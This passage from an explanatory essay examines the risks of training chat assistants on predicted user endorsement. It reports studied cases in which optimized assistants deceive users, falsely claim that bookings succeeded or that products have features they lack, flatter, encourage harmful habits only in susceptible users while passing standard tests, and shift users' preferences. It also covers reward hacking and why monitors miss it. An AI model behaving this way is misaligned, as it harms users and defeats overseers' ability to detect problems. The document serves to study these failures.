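The simplest remedy is to cap n. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled answers to check whether the top-scoring eighth were worse than average and to choose a cap, then tested the cap on the other half. In the six combinations where the top eighth were worse than average, capping improved accuracy by about 9 percentage points over best-of-32. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the best n from a sample of gold rewards. Both methods require knowing how good individual answers were, which an endorsement survey doesn't measure. The company could ask experts to grade answers or, as suggested earlier, survey groups who get different values of n.

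Yano and colleagues avoid needing labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming that the one with the higher average represents correct answers. With predicted endorsement, that assumption could be badly wrong, because the higher curve might represent flattering answers.

Two other methods apply pessimism, which means distrusting high scores where the predictor may be wrong. Huang and colleagues' method rejects drafts that score below a threshold and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. This limits how much more likely any answer can become, even if the assistant writes thousands of drafts. In a test on school mathematics problems with 8,192 drafts, best-of-n with a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the assistant's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method kept it about level. With the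 two strongest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by about 12 or 13%.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, considered this too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones. They instead lowered the scores of individual drafts that looked unfamiliar. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward model's score. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter assistant and up to 512 drafts. The table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

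| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and sending the most familiar draft worked best. The penalty evidently helped there mainly by reducing the influence of a reward model that predicted poorly. A company would learn more from this about when to stop using its predictor than about how to improve it.

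The penalty would be the easiest of these remedies to apply to endorsement, since the network is trained on ordinary answers and doesn't require outcomes. It would help against drafts unlike anything in the survey data, but flattery isn't unusual. If the respondents' conversations are full of praise, a draft that praises the user will resemble them, and the prediction that the user will endorse it may be correct. If the assistant seldom disagrees with users, the penalty could even make things worse by holding back honest disagreement.

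### When chosen answers become training data

Best-of-n leaves the assistant unchanged until somebody trains on the answers it picks. A company might do this deliberately to save money. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to write the answers that best-of-n would have chosen, so that each answer needs only one draft. A company could also do this by accident if it builds training data for its next model from conversation logs, because those logs contain only the drafts that best-of-n picked.

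Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n selection produces the same distribution of answers as a particular form of RLHF training. In that form, the reward is the logarithm of an answer's score percentile, apart from a small correction for repeated drafts, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1/(n − 1). A larger n therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty.

If the model imitates the winners of best-of-4 perfectly, users see no difference at first. But the company can then run best-of-4 on the new model, which is equivalent to best-of-16 on the original, and train on those winners too. After M rounds, a single answer from the model is equivalent to the best of 4^M drafts from the original. The table shows how this affects a kind of answer that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the original drafts and always scores highest. It also gives the gains from the good and poor proxies in the earlier best-of-n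 example.

| Rounds of training on best-of-4 | Equivalent n | Share of the rare answer | Gain with the good proxy | Gain with the poor proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6% | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 64 | 6.2% | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 256 | 23% | 1.22 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 64% | 1.25 | −0.53 |

Each round needs only four drafts per prompt, so limited compute no longer keeps the selection weak. The table assumes that the model imitates the selected drafts perfectly and that the predictor does not change. In practice, fine-tuning also changes answers to prompts outside the scored set.

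The company could retrain the predictor between rounds. Irvine and colleagues planned something similar, alternately fine-tuning the chatbot and its predictor on the latest conversations. New surveys would correct some of the predictor's mistakes, at least for the first few rounds, but not a bias that comes from the users. If people endorse flattery, each new predictor will learn to score it highly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that models and their evaluators often end up with the same blind spots when each adapts to the other.

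### Closer to training than to monitoring

Best-of-n is better thought of as a weak form of training. The claim that endorsement stays informative until a company trains on it would class best-of-n as safe, along with dashboards and launch gates, but this is mostly a mistake. A dashboard doesn't change any answers, and a launch gate is used only a few times a year, with results from real surveys. Best-of-n affects every message and relies on a predictor that makes errors of its own. It also affects the next survey, because respondents will have spent three months reading answers picked to raise their ratings.

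Using predicted endorsement to choose among two to four drafts is weak enough optimization to be worth trying, provided that nobody trains a model on the chosen drafts. The company can turn the selection off and restore the old assistant the same day. It can also keep the discarded drafts, which would let it check for problems much faster than with a survey. Reviewers could read all four drafts for each of 500 messages without knowing which one the assistant had sent. If 10% of all the drafts contained unearned praise but 34% of the sent ones did, the company would know within days that its predictor gave higher scores to unearned praise.

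## Using endorsement as a reinforcement-learning reward

Reinforcement learning can use the same predicted endorsement scores as best-of-n, but it changes the assistant that writes the drafts. Each update builds on the last, so an answer the original assistant would almost never have given can become the trained assistant's usual one.

### How training reaches rare answers

Suppose one in a million of the assistant's answers tells the user that their judgement is so good they need nobody else's advice. Best-of-4 can raise that to at most four in a million. Now suppose each training update multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.02. Halfway through a run of 1,000 updates, these answers make up 2% of the total, so someone who checked the assistant then would see little wrong. They make up about half after 700 updates and more than 99% by the end.

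This calculation doesn't account for the fact that training can reinforce only answers the assistant actually writes, and the assistant might never write a one-in-a-million answer. But training can reach such an answer in stages. If a tenth of answers contain a compliment and training makes compliments universal, perhaps a tenth of the new answers contain a warmer one. Six such stages lead to an answer that the original assistant would have given once in a million times. As Wahi points out, such answers were already possible, because a language model gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability; training makes them common enough to matter.

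A reward can therefore look accurate before training and still lead to bad answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Before training, the assistant gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation between reward and quality is 0.88 when each answer is weighted by how often the assistant gives it, but the worst answer still gets a slightly higher reward than the best.

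The table shows how the averages change as optimization gets stronger. With a KL penalty of weight β, training that reaches its optimum multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Method | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Training, β = 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
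| Training, β = 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Training, β = 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Training with no penalty | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A moderate amount of training does slightly better than best-of-4. Further training cuts quality by more than half while raising the reward by only 0.02, so a company tracking the reward would see almost no sign of the decline.

### When flattery varies more than benefit

In the earlier example of ten launches, benefit and bias each had a standard deviation of 1 point across candidates, so half of any gain in endorsement was benefit. Suppose that benefit still has a standard deviation of 1 point across the assistants that training can produce, but bias has one of 5 points. Benefit then makes up 1/(1 + 25), or about 4%, of any gain, so a 10-point rise in endorsement brings about 0.4 points of benefit instead of 5. The correlation between score and benefit falls from 0.71 to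 0.20, so the score is also much less useful for monitoring.

These figures are invented, but bias probably does vary more widely under training. An assistant can adopt almost any tone, while the quality of its advice is limited by what it can work out.

Wider variation in bias also makes it easier for higher scores to predict less benefit. If bias has a standard deviation of 5 and benefit has a standard deviation of 1, this happens whenever the correlation between them is below −0.2. At a correlation of −0.5, a 10-point rise in endorsement predicts a 0.7-point loss of benefit. A mild tendency for flattering assistants to be less useful might therefore be harmless when the score is used as a launch gate, but still make training on it counterproductive.

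### Training on approval from simulated users

The most direct experiments on user approval as a reward come from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, in four settings, with other language models playing the users. In each round, the simulated users talked to the assistant and rated its answers. Training then made the best-rated kinds of answer more likely and the worst-rated kinds less likely.

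| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Approval of a harmful habit they wanted to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Being told that a booking had succeeded, when the booking tool had failed | To report success falsely, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Conversations in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
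| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model almost always behaved well in these settings, apart from some lapses in advice on risky choices. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. New behaviour arose only through random variation in the model's answers, so this is some evidence that small changes can add up to a large change in behaviour.

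In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible in the emotional-support setting, and gave the assistant a short profile of each user that included character traits. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others sensible advice.

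A company could easily miss a change like this. A survey of 400 people would include about 8 susceptible users. If training raised their endorsement from 40 to 90, the average score would rise by 1 point, no more than its standard error. If the assistant went from giving these users a harmful answer once in 1,000 times to always giving one, the KL divergence per answer, averaged across all users, would be about 0.14 nats, well below the 0.64 nats that best-of-4 sampling can add.

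Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the scores were often no worse than before training. The model trained with 2% susceptible users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. Language models that judged conversations from the training settings could recognise blatant cases in emotional support and politics but often missed subtler ones in booking and risky choices.

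Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in examples from safety datasets barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from booking instead.

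These experiments show what training can do if some users reward harm, but not how many real users would. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, and the profiles made susceptible users easy to recognise. Follow-up experiments suggested that subtler cues could be enough, but half of the users in those experiments were susceptible. Conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, and users rated them immediately. Extending conversations to as many as ten exchanges did not produce clearly more harm, which Williams and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

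An assistant trained on endorsement could also target individual users. It usually has no history with paid raters, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. But the users who answer an endorsement survey have talked to the assistant for three months, and it may remember much of what they said.

The rewards in these experiments came directly from the simulated users, without a predictor, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments only the predictor could be wrong. User error and predictor error were each enough to cause a decline, and training on predicted endorsement would involve both.

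### When a limit on change gives no protection

A KL penalty may not protect users if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

The proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart* gets the whole gain in reward from a tiny share of answers. It raises the total probability of answers scoring above some high value t from q to s = 10/t, leaving the distribution otherwise unchanged. The average reward rises by at least 10 points, since a share 10/t of answers now scores more than t. The KL divergence is roughly s·log(s/q). It approaches zero as t grows, because s shrinks in proportion to 1/t while log(1/q) grows more slowly than t due to the heavy tail.

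The table compares an exponential tail, q = exp(−t), with a heavy tail, q = exp(−√t). The last column gives a different measure of change.

| Threshold t | New share of answers above it | KL, exponential tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 nats | 0.26 nats | 22 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 nats | 0.01 nats | 977 nats |

When the tail is heavy, an assistant can achieve the same 10-point gain with almost no divergence if the answers it favours are rare enough. Benefit barely changes, because at least 99% of answers stay the same. A stronger penalty doesn't rule out such assistants.

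In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose penalizing Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. Rényi divergence of order 2, the version in the table, averages the increase before taking the logarithm, so it heavily penalizes making a very rare answer far more likely. They prove that capping Rényi divergence limits the gain in reward for heavy tails like the one in the table. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, the Rényi penalty also kept the reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. The Rényi penalty limits how far the assistant can exploit extreme scores, but it does not make ordinary scores more accurate.

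Heavy tails may be rare in practice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models on random text, and one of them also on answers from a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. A search for text that one of the models would score very highly also found nothing worth exploiting. Giving the best text it found as 1% of answers would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. According to the paper, ordinary training would also probably not settle on the worst assistants it describes. For endorsement, an easy precaution is to cap predicted scores at 100, the highest score the survey allows.

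Light tails guarantee more benefit only if the errors are also unrelated to benefit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that a relationship between the two explains the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, but it has no direct evidence. It gives an example in which errors average zero at every level of benefit but occur only when benefit is within one standard deviation of average. The highest scores then go mostly to middling options with large positive errors. The paper wrongly says that very strong selection returns benefit to its average; benefit instead approaches one standard deviation above average and goes no higher.

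### Rewarding an outcome instead of an answer

An endorsement reward concerns how a user feels months later, and there may be many ways to bring that about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study rewards of this general type, which score outcomes without regard to how a system achieved them. They ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed reward must contain before a highly capable system can safely maximize it. Their lower bound, in bits, is

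(1/p) × D(v, u)

Here p is the highest chance a capable system has of bringing about any single outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. True value runs from −1 to 1, v is the lowest acceptable average true value, and u is roughly the average true value when a capable system maximizes a randomly chosen reward. D(v, u) is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability u.

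If v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is achievable more than one time in a million, p is 0.000001 and the reward must contain at least D/p, or 2.3 million bits. D is divided by p because the system probably can't reach any particular good outcome, so the reward has to identify many of them. By comparison, 4,000 survey ratings from 0 to 100 contain at most 27,000 bits.

This is weaker evidence about endorsement than it may seem. The bound counts everything the reward model has learned about people's preferences, including from the text used to train the underlying language model, which could be far more than the survey adds. More importantly, the proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption only by letting outcomes in the same group have identical values, and values in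 different groups remain unrelated. But reward models depend on learning general patterns across outcomes, such as that people dislike being lied to. The theorem also assumes a system that has thorough information about its environment and finds the best possible plan, whereas today's training methods find only some of the ways to raise a reward.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. If some of the initially best-looking policies are better than others, then for any limit on how much information a reward can contain, some reward within that limit improves on the starting point when optimized by a limited amount. This supports moderate optimization in principle, but it doesn't show that endorsement is such a reward or when a company should stop optimizing.

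### A verbal habit that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a rare clear view of one reward's side effects in a production system. It traces why the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company first saw the pattern in November, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher asked for those two words to be included in the investigation.

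The cause became clear only after GPT-5.4, when the habit grew more noticeable. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training problems that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with creature words.

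OpenAI applied that reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers, though from a lower level. Some of the model's answers probably then reinforced the habit when they were reused as training examples, since OpenAI found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5.

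In March OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward, and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

A company that rewarded endorsement only in conversations about relationships could have a similar problem. If warm reassurance scored well there, the assistant might also start reassuring programmers about faulty code. Dropping the reward later might not remove the habit from models trained on the earlier assistant's answers. The habit would also be harder to trace, because software can count mentions of goblins more easily than it can tell whether reassurance is deserved.

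The assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to confine its harmful behaviour to a few users, whereas the goblin habit spread. One possible reason for the difference is that most of the simulated users rated harmful answers poorly, so the assistant earned more reward by telling users apart. Perhaps nothing in OpenAI's training discouraged occasional mentions of goblins elsewhere. If so, a broad range of rewards would stop some habits from spreading, but could also teach the assistant to show those habits only to the people who reward them.

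### The case for training on endorsement anyway

Reinforcement learning needs some reward, and the alternatives to endorsement have problems too. Thumbs-up ratings can reward a message that the user later regrets sending, while endorsement at least gives the user time to reconsider. If the bias in thumbs-up ratings had a standard deviation of 8 points, compared with 5 for endorsement, and benefit still had a standard deviation of 1, the same strength of optimization would yield about 60% more benefit with endorsement than with thumbs-up ratings.

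However, a company would have millions of thumbs ratings and only a few thousand surveys. Suppose it could predict thumbs ratings almost perfectly. In this example, endorsement would lose its advantage if the errors in predicting it had a standard deviation of more than about 6 points. Errors that large are quite possible with 4,000 surveys, so endorsement could be a worse reward than thumbs ratings even though it is a better measure. For code, passing tests is probably a better main reward than either kind of rating.

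Combining endorsement with other rewards helps, but perhaps less than hoped. Averaging it with a second score that has an equally large, unrelated bias raises the share of a gain that comes from benefit from 4% to 7%. If the two biases have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises only to 5%. Penalising bias directly could help much more. A detector of unearned praise that cancelled four fifths of the bias would bring the share back to half. But training would then favour whatever flattery the detector missed, much as the booking assistant switched from lying to discouragement. The reward used for the GPT-4o update also combined several signals but did not prevent sycophancy.

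Early stopping requires some way to tell when further training has become harmful. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes an experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half and built a reward model from each half. They trained an assistant on one reward model and tested it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. A company could similarly split its endorsement surveys and build two predictors of endorsement, though each would have half as much data. The test would catch errors specific to one predictor, but it would miss flattery that users endorse, because both predictors would learn to reward it. Williams and colleagues' assistants also became harmful within a few rounds of training, which leaves little time to stop.

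As with best-of-n, new surveys would correct some of the predictor's errors but not users' misjudgements. A commenter on the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests that errors might stay smaller than real differences in value if the reward model were as capable as the assistant and constantly updated. But Williams and colleagues' assistant received new ratings in every round and still got worse.

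Training on endorsement is therefore easiest to justify when endorsement is a small part of the reward, most of the rest depends on results that someone can check, and the training run is short. Relationship advice doesn't meet the second condition, but endorsement would be most useful there because companies have so few other ways to judge the advice.

### Which kinds of decline researchers have shown

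| Kind of decline | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The predicted score rises while the judgements it predicts get worse | Shown in experiments that used a reward model in place of people |
| Users' own approval rises while the assistant treats them worse | Shown with simulated users; the GPT-4o update fits this pattern, but without a controlled comparison |
| A rewarded habit spreads beyond its setting | Measured in ChatGPT, for a harmless habit |
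| Reward rises without limit under a KL penalty while benefit stays flat | Proved for heavy-tailed errors; the reward models tested mostly looked light-tailed |
| A highly capable system causes a catastrophe by maximizing a fixed reward | Proved under strong assumptions, without experiments |
| Endorsement collected months later stops tracking benefit after training | Argued by analogy with the cases above |

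## Whether asking users later protects the measure

Asking users later helps because they have had time to discover false promises. If an assistant says a job offer looks excellent, a user who rates that advice the same day has to guess how the job will turn out, while a user three months into the job has less to guess. But later judgements also depend on what users remember and what they have got used to, and an assistant trained on those judgements could learn to exploit memory and habit instead.

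After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI chose to rely more on asking users later. In an April 2025 statement, it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The same statement describes how OpenAI uses thumbs ratings to train its models, so the plan probably covered training as well as monitoring. By August, OpenAI had changed how it uses feedback and was treating return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It did not explain in either the April or the August statement how it measures long-term satisfaction.

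Joe Edelman, a co-founder of the Meaning Alignment Institute, objected that long-term satisfaction will correlate with addiction. The objection is strongest if a company measures satisfaction by return visits, since people also return to things they are addicted to. Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning* describes using reading time, continued chatting and return visits to train chatbots for companionship and interactive fiction. In one experiment, seven-day retention of new users rose by 14.6% and conversations lasted 22.5% longer. Kaon warns that a model can inflate these measures by padding its replies, so Kaon counts time only when a separate quality score is high enough. This check may stop padding, but a well-written story can still be compulsive, and Kaon doesn't report whether users were better off.

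Endorsement is less vulnerable to this objection because people who feel hooked can say so, much as some people in Cheng and colleagues' study said they used AI more than they would like. But an endorsement survey would still miss people who are happy to depend on an assistant.

### Rating advice after the outcome

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared training on feedback given before the outcome with training on feedback given after it. They argue that advice is valuable because of what happens when someone acts on it. A person who rates advice before acting has to predict the result, partly from what the assistant has just told them, so the assistant can earn a higher rating by making them more optimistic. If the person rates the advice after the outcome, the assistant has to lead them to a choice that turns out well to earn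 a higher rating.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it can be unethical to let people suffer bad ones. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the outcomes. A language model plays a user who talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A world model then predicts the result of that decision, and a judge gives feedback after seeing it. The world model doesn't take the assistant's claims into account, so if the assistant falsely tells the user that a television has a feature, the television in the simulated outcome still lacks it.

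Asking users for feedback after a simulated outcome removes the assistant's incentive to create false expectations, even if the world model is sometimes wrong. But the assistant could still exploit some of the world model's mistakes. For example, if the simulation consistently overrated expensive televisions, the assistant could learn to recommend them.

Liang and colleagues also proved that feedback gets exponentially closer to the full value of the advice as the evaluator sees more of its consequences. Suppose each month's consequences matter 90% as much as those of the month before. A survey after three months then covers 27% of the total weight (1 − 0.9³), and one after a year covers 72%. The proof assumes that the evaluator's preferences never change and that they make only random errors in judging what they have seen. Both assumptions could fail for someone who has spent a year relying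 on an assistant.

### Three simulated advice services

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each, the assistant could see the prices and eight features of three options, while the user had to ask about the features. The user had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues defined true utility as 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the purchase failed the requirement. Otherwise, true utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A user who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $1,438 scored 0.77.

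For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons from Llama-3.1-70B, which played both the user and the judge. It chose between two conversations either right after the user's decision or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers used these choices to train smaller assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In the shopping task, training a 7-billion-parameter assistant with PPO on immediate feedback raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight feedback gave lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher true utility (0.18). Utility still reached 0.12 when the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes, though less accurately.

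The researchers then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
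|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good. The hindsight ratings revealed a large difference.

### What training did to the immediate rating

Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant (p = 0.0005, meaning that a correlation this strong would rarely arise by chance). There was no significant correlation among people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47).

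This supports the claim that a measure can work for monitoring and fail as a reward. Both groups answered the same question about the same kind of purchase, but the rating was informative only for the assistant that hadn't trained on it. An honest assistant describes products accurately, so satisfied users have usually found something suitable, but an assistant that calls everything suitable can satisfy people whatever they buy.

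A lack of variation in outcomes doesn't explain the missing correlation. True utility varied more among people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback (a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 0.60), which should have made a correlation easier to find.

Still, the evidence is weaker than the two p-values make it look. Liang and colleagues don't report the correlations. With about 100 people per assistant, the p-values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.34 and 0.07, and the second could be positive or negative. If both are positive, the difference is barely significant at the 5% level. The human study also had no assistant without this training, so immediate ratings may have been uninformative to begin with, and hindsight training may have made them informative by making the assistant more honest.

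The same study counts against a blanket rule that companies should never train on users' judgements. Hindsight feedback is a judgement too, and training on it produced higher hindsight ratings, better purchases and less regret. The assistant's greater honesty also seems to have carried over to other tasks. Training on hindsight feedback from shopping alone raised the average score on one set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback left it at 0.43. Training on users' judgements can work if the easiest way for the assistant to get a better judgement is to help the user.

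### Why shopping is an easy case

Each purchase in the study had a known right answer, and participants learned directly whether the product met their requirement, so their second rating was close to a factual report. But someone who leaves their partner after using a relationship-advice assistant can't find out what would have happened if they had stayed.

The delay was also very short. The median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes, too soon to forget the conversation or come to depend on the assistant. The training outcomes were simulated, the assistants were small by current standards, and a language model supplied the feedback. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, that model's preferred shop always matched the majority's, so it was a good stand-in for people on this task. It might be a worse one for someone looking back on three months of personal advice.

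Even in this simple setting, one hindsight-trained assistant made a false claim that hindsight didn't expose. A simulated customer who couldn't see prices wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed without any basis that a third model, at $584, had them too, and the customer bought it. The hindsight-trained assistant said the $950 model was the only suitable one. The customer bought it and would have learned afterwards that its racks were adjustable, but not that another suitable model cost $180 less.

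Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, in which the judge learns only about the chosen product. They also tested a version in which the judge learns about every option, but real users rarely find out about the good advice they didn't get.

### What delay leaves exposed

At least four influences on endorsement can survive a three-month wait:

- People may remember only a few vivid exchanges out of hundreds, so an assistant can gain by making its successes more memorable than its failures.
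- Users who have organised their work around the assistant may approve of it partly because giving it up would be hard.
- Users judge by the standards they hold when the survey arrives, and the assistant may have helped to change them.
- People who stopped using the assistant in the first month are probably the least likely to reply.

Companies already face a version of the last problem in ordinary experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It lists the over-representation of highly active users as an open challenge, because the same change may affect less active users differently.

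Training on a delayed measure also increases the remaining bias more than training on immediate ratings does. In the earlier comparison of rewards, the standard deviation across possible assistants was 1 point for benefit, 8 for the bias in thumbs-up ratings, and 5 for the bias in endorsement. Suppose thumbs-up ratings also contain the endorsement bias, and the rest of their bias comes from false expectations that disappear once users see the outcome. If these two parts are uncorrelated, false expectations have a standard deviation of √(64 − 25), or about 6.2 points. The table shows what happens if training raises either the thumbs-up score or the endorsement score by two of its own standard deviations.

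| Change, in points | Training on thumbs-up ratings | Training on endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| False expectations | +9.7 | 0 |
| Bias that survives the delay | +6.2 | +9.8 |

Compared with training on thumbs-up ratings, training on endorsement again yields more benefit and creates no false expectations, but it produces 58% more of the surviving bias. This is a good trade if the surviving bias is mostly a fondness for the assistant's tone. It could be a bad one if the bias comes from dependence, because users eventually notice a broken promise but may never notice that they depend on the assistant.

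### When the assistant changes the judge

Changed standards are especially hard to deal with because the person answering the survey is the one the assistant has influenced. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health increases that satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly, feels content and endorses the assistant's influence, even though her earlier self might have been horrified.

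Waiting longer can make this problem worse, because it gives the assistant more time to collect high ratings from a user it has influenced. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates them at first and rates the experience −100. The exposure turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings add up to 0 over two rounds and 800 over ten. A single survey at the end would be even worse, because it would miss his initial objection entirely.

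Asking people at the start what they want has the opposite flaw. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences, which keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the assistant should do nothing in many situations. Because the examples are invented, they show that a survey can't be assumed to detect changes in people's standards, but not how much real assistants cause such changes.

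Shifting standards can also hide real benefit. Replication Index, a blog, notes that people's standards rise as their housing, income or possessions improve, so their satisfaction may barely increase. Someone whose assistant has made them a better programmer may judge its help more harshly than a beginner would.

### How the pressure moves to a predictor

Users' later survey answers are too scarce and too hard to trace to particular responses to serve as a reward, so developers would instead train the assistant on scores from a model that predicts endorsement. That model would score each response within seconds, months before the user knows how things turned out. If a confident tone predicted endorsement in past surveys, the assistant could earn reward by sounding confident, whether or not the user later endorsed the response.

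Asking users sooner produces more data but gives them less hindsight. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on the user's next message, which is easy to connect to the answer that prompted it. If someone asks for only YES or NO and then complains about getting a sentence, the method uses the complaint to identify the words that look like mistakes. That works for an ignored instruction, but bad advice about a job may still look fine to the user when they send their next message.

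Economists face a similar problem when they want to know a programme's effects before the long-term results arrive. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. This prediction, the surrogate index, is the average long-term outcome in past data for people with the same early outcomes and background. In a new experiment, they calculate the index for each participant and compare its average between those who received the programme and those who didn't.

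In a test of the method on a job-training programme in California, the first six quarters of data were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than those of estimates based on the actual nine-year outcomes.

The method relies on three assumptions. First, the new experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early results must predict the late outcome in the same way in the new experiment as in the past data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Third, among people with the same early results and background, knowing who received the programme must not help predict their late outcomes, an assumption called surrogacy.

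Optimizing the index tends to make it a less reliable predictor of later endorsement. Suppose that, in past surveys, users who said in the first week that they had learned something gave their reliance an average endorsement score of 70 when asked later, while other users gave it 50. A new version raises the share who say they learned something from 40% to 60%. The index then predicts a 4-point rise in endorsement (0.2 × 20).

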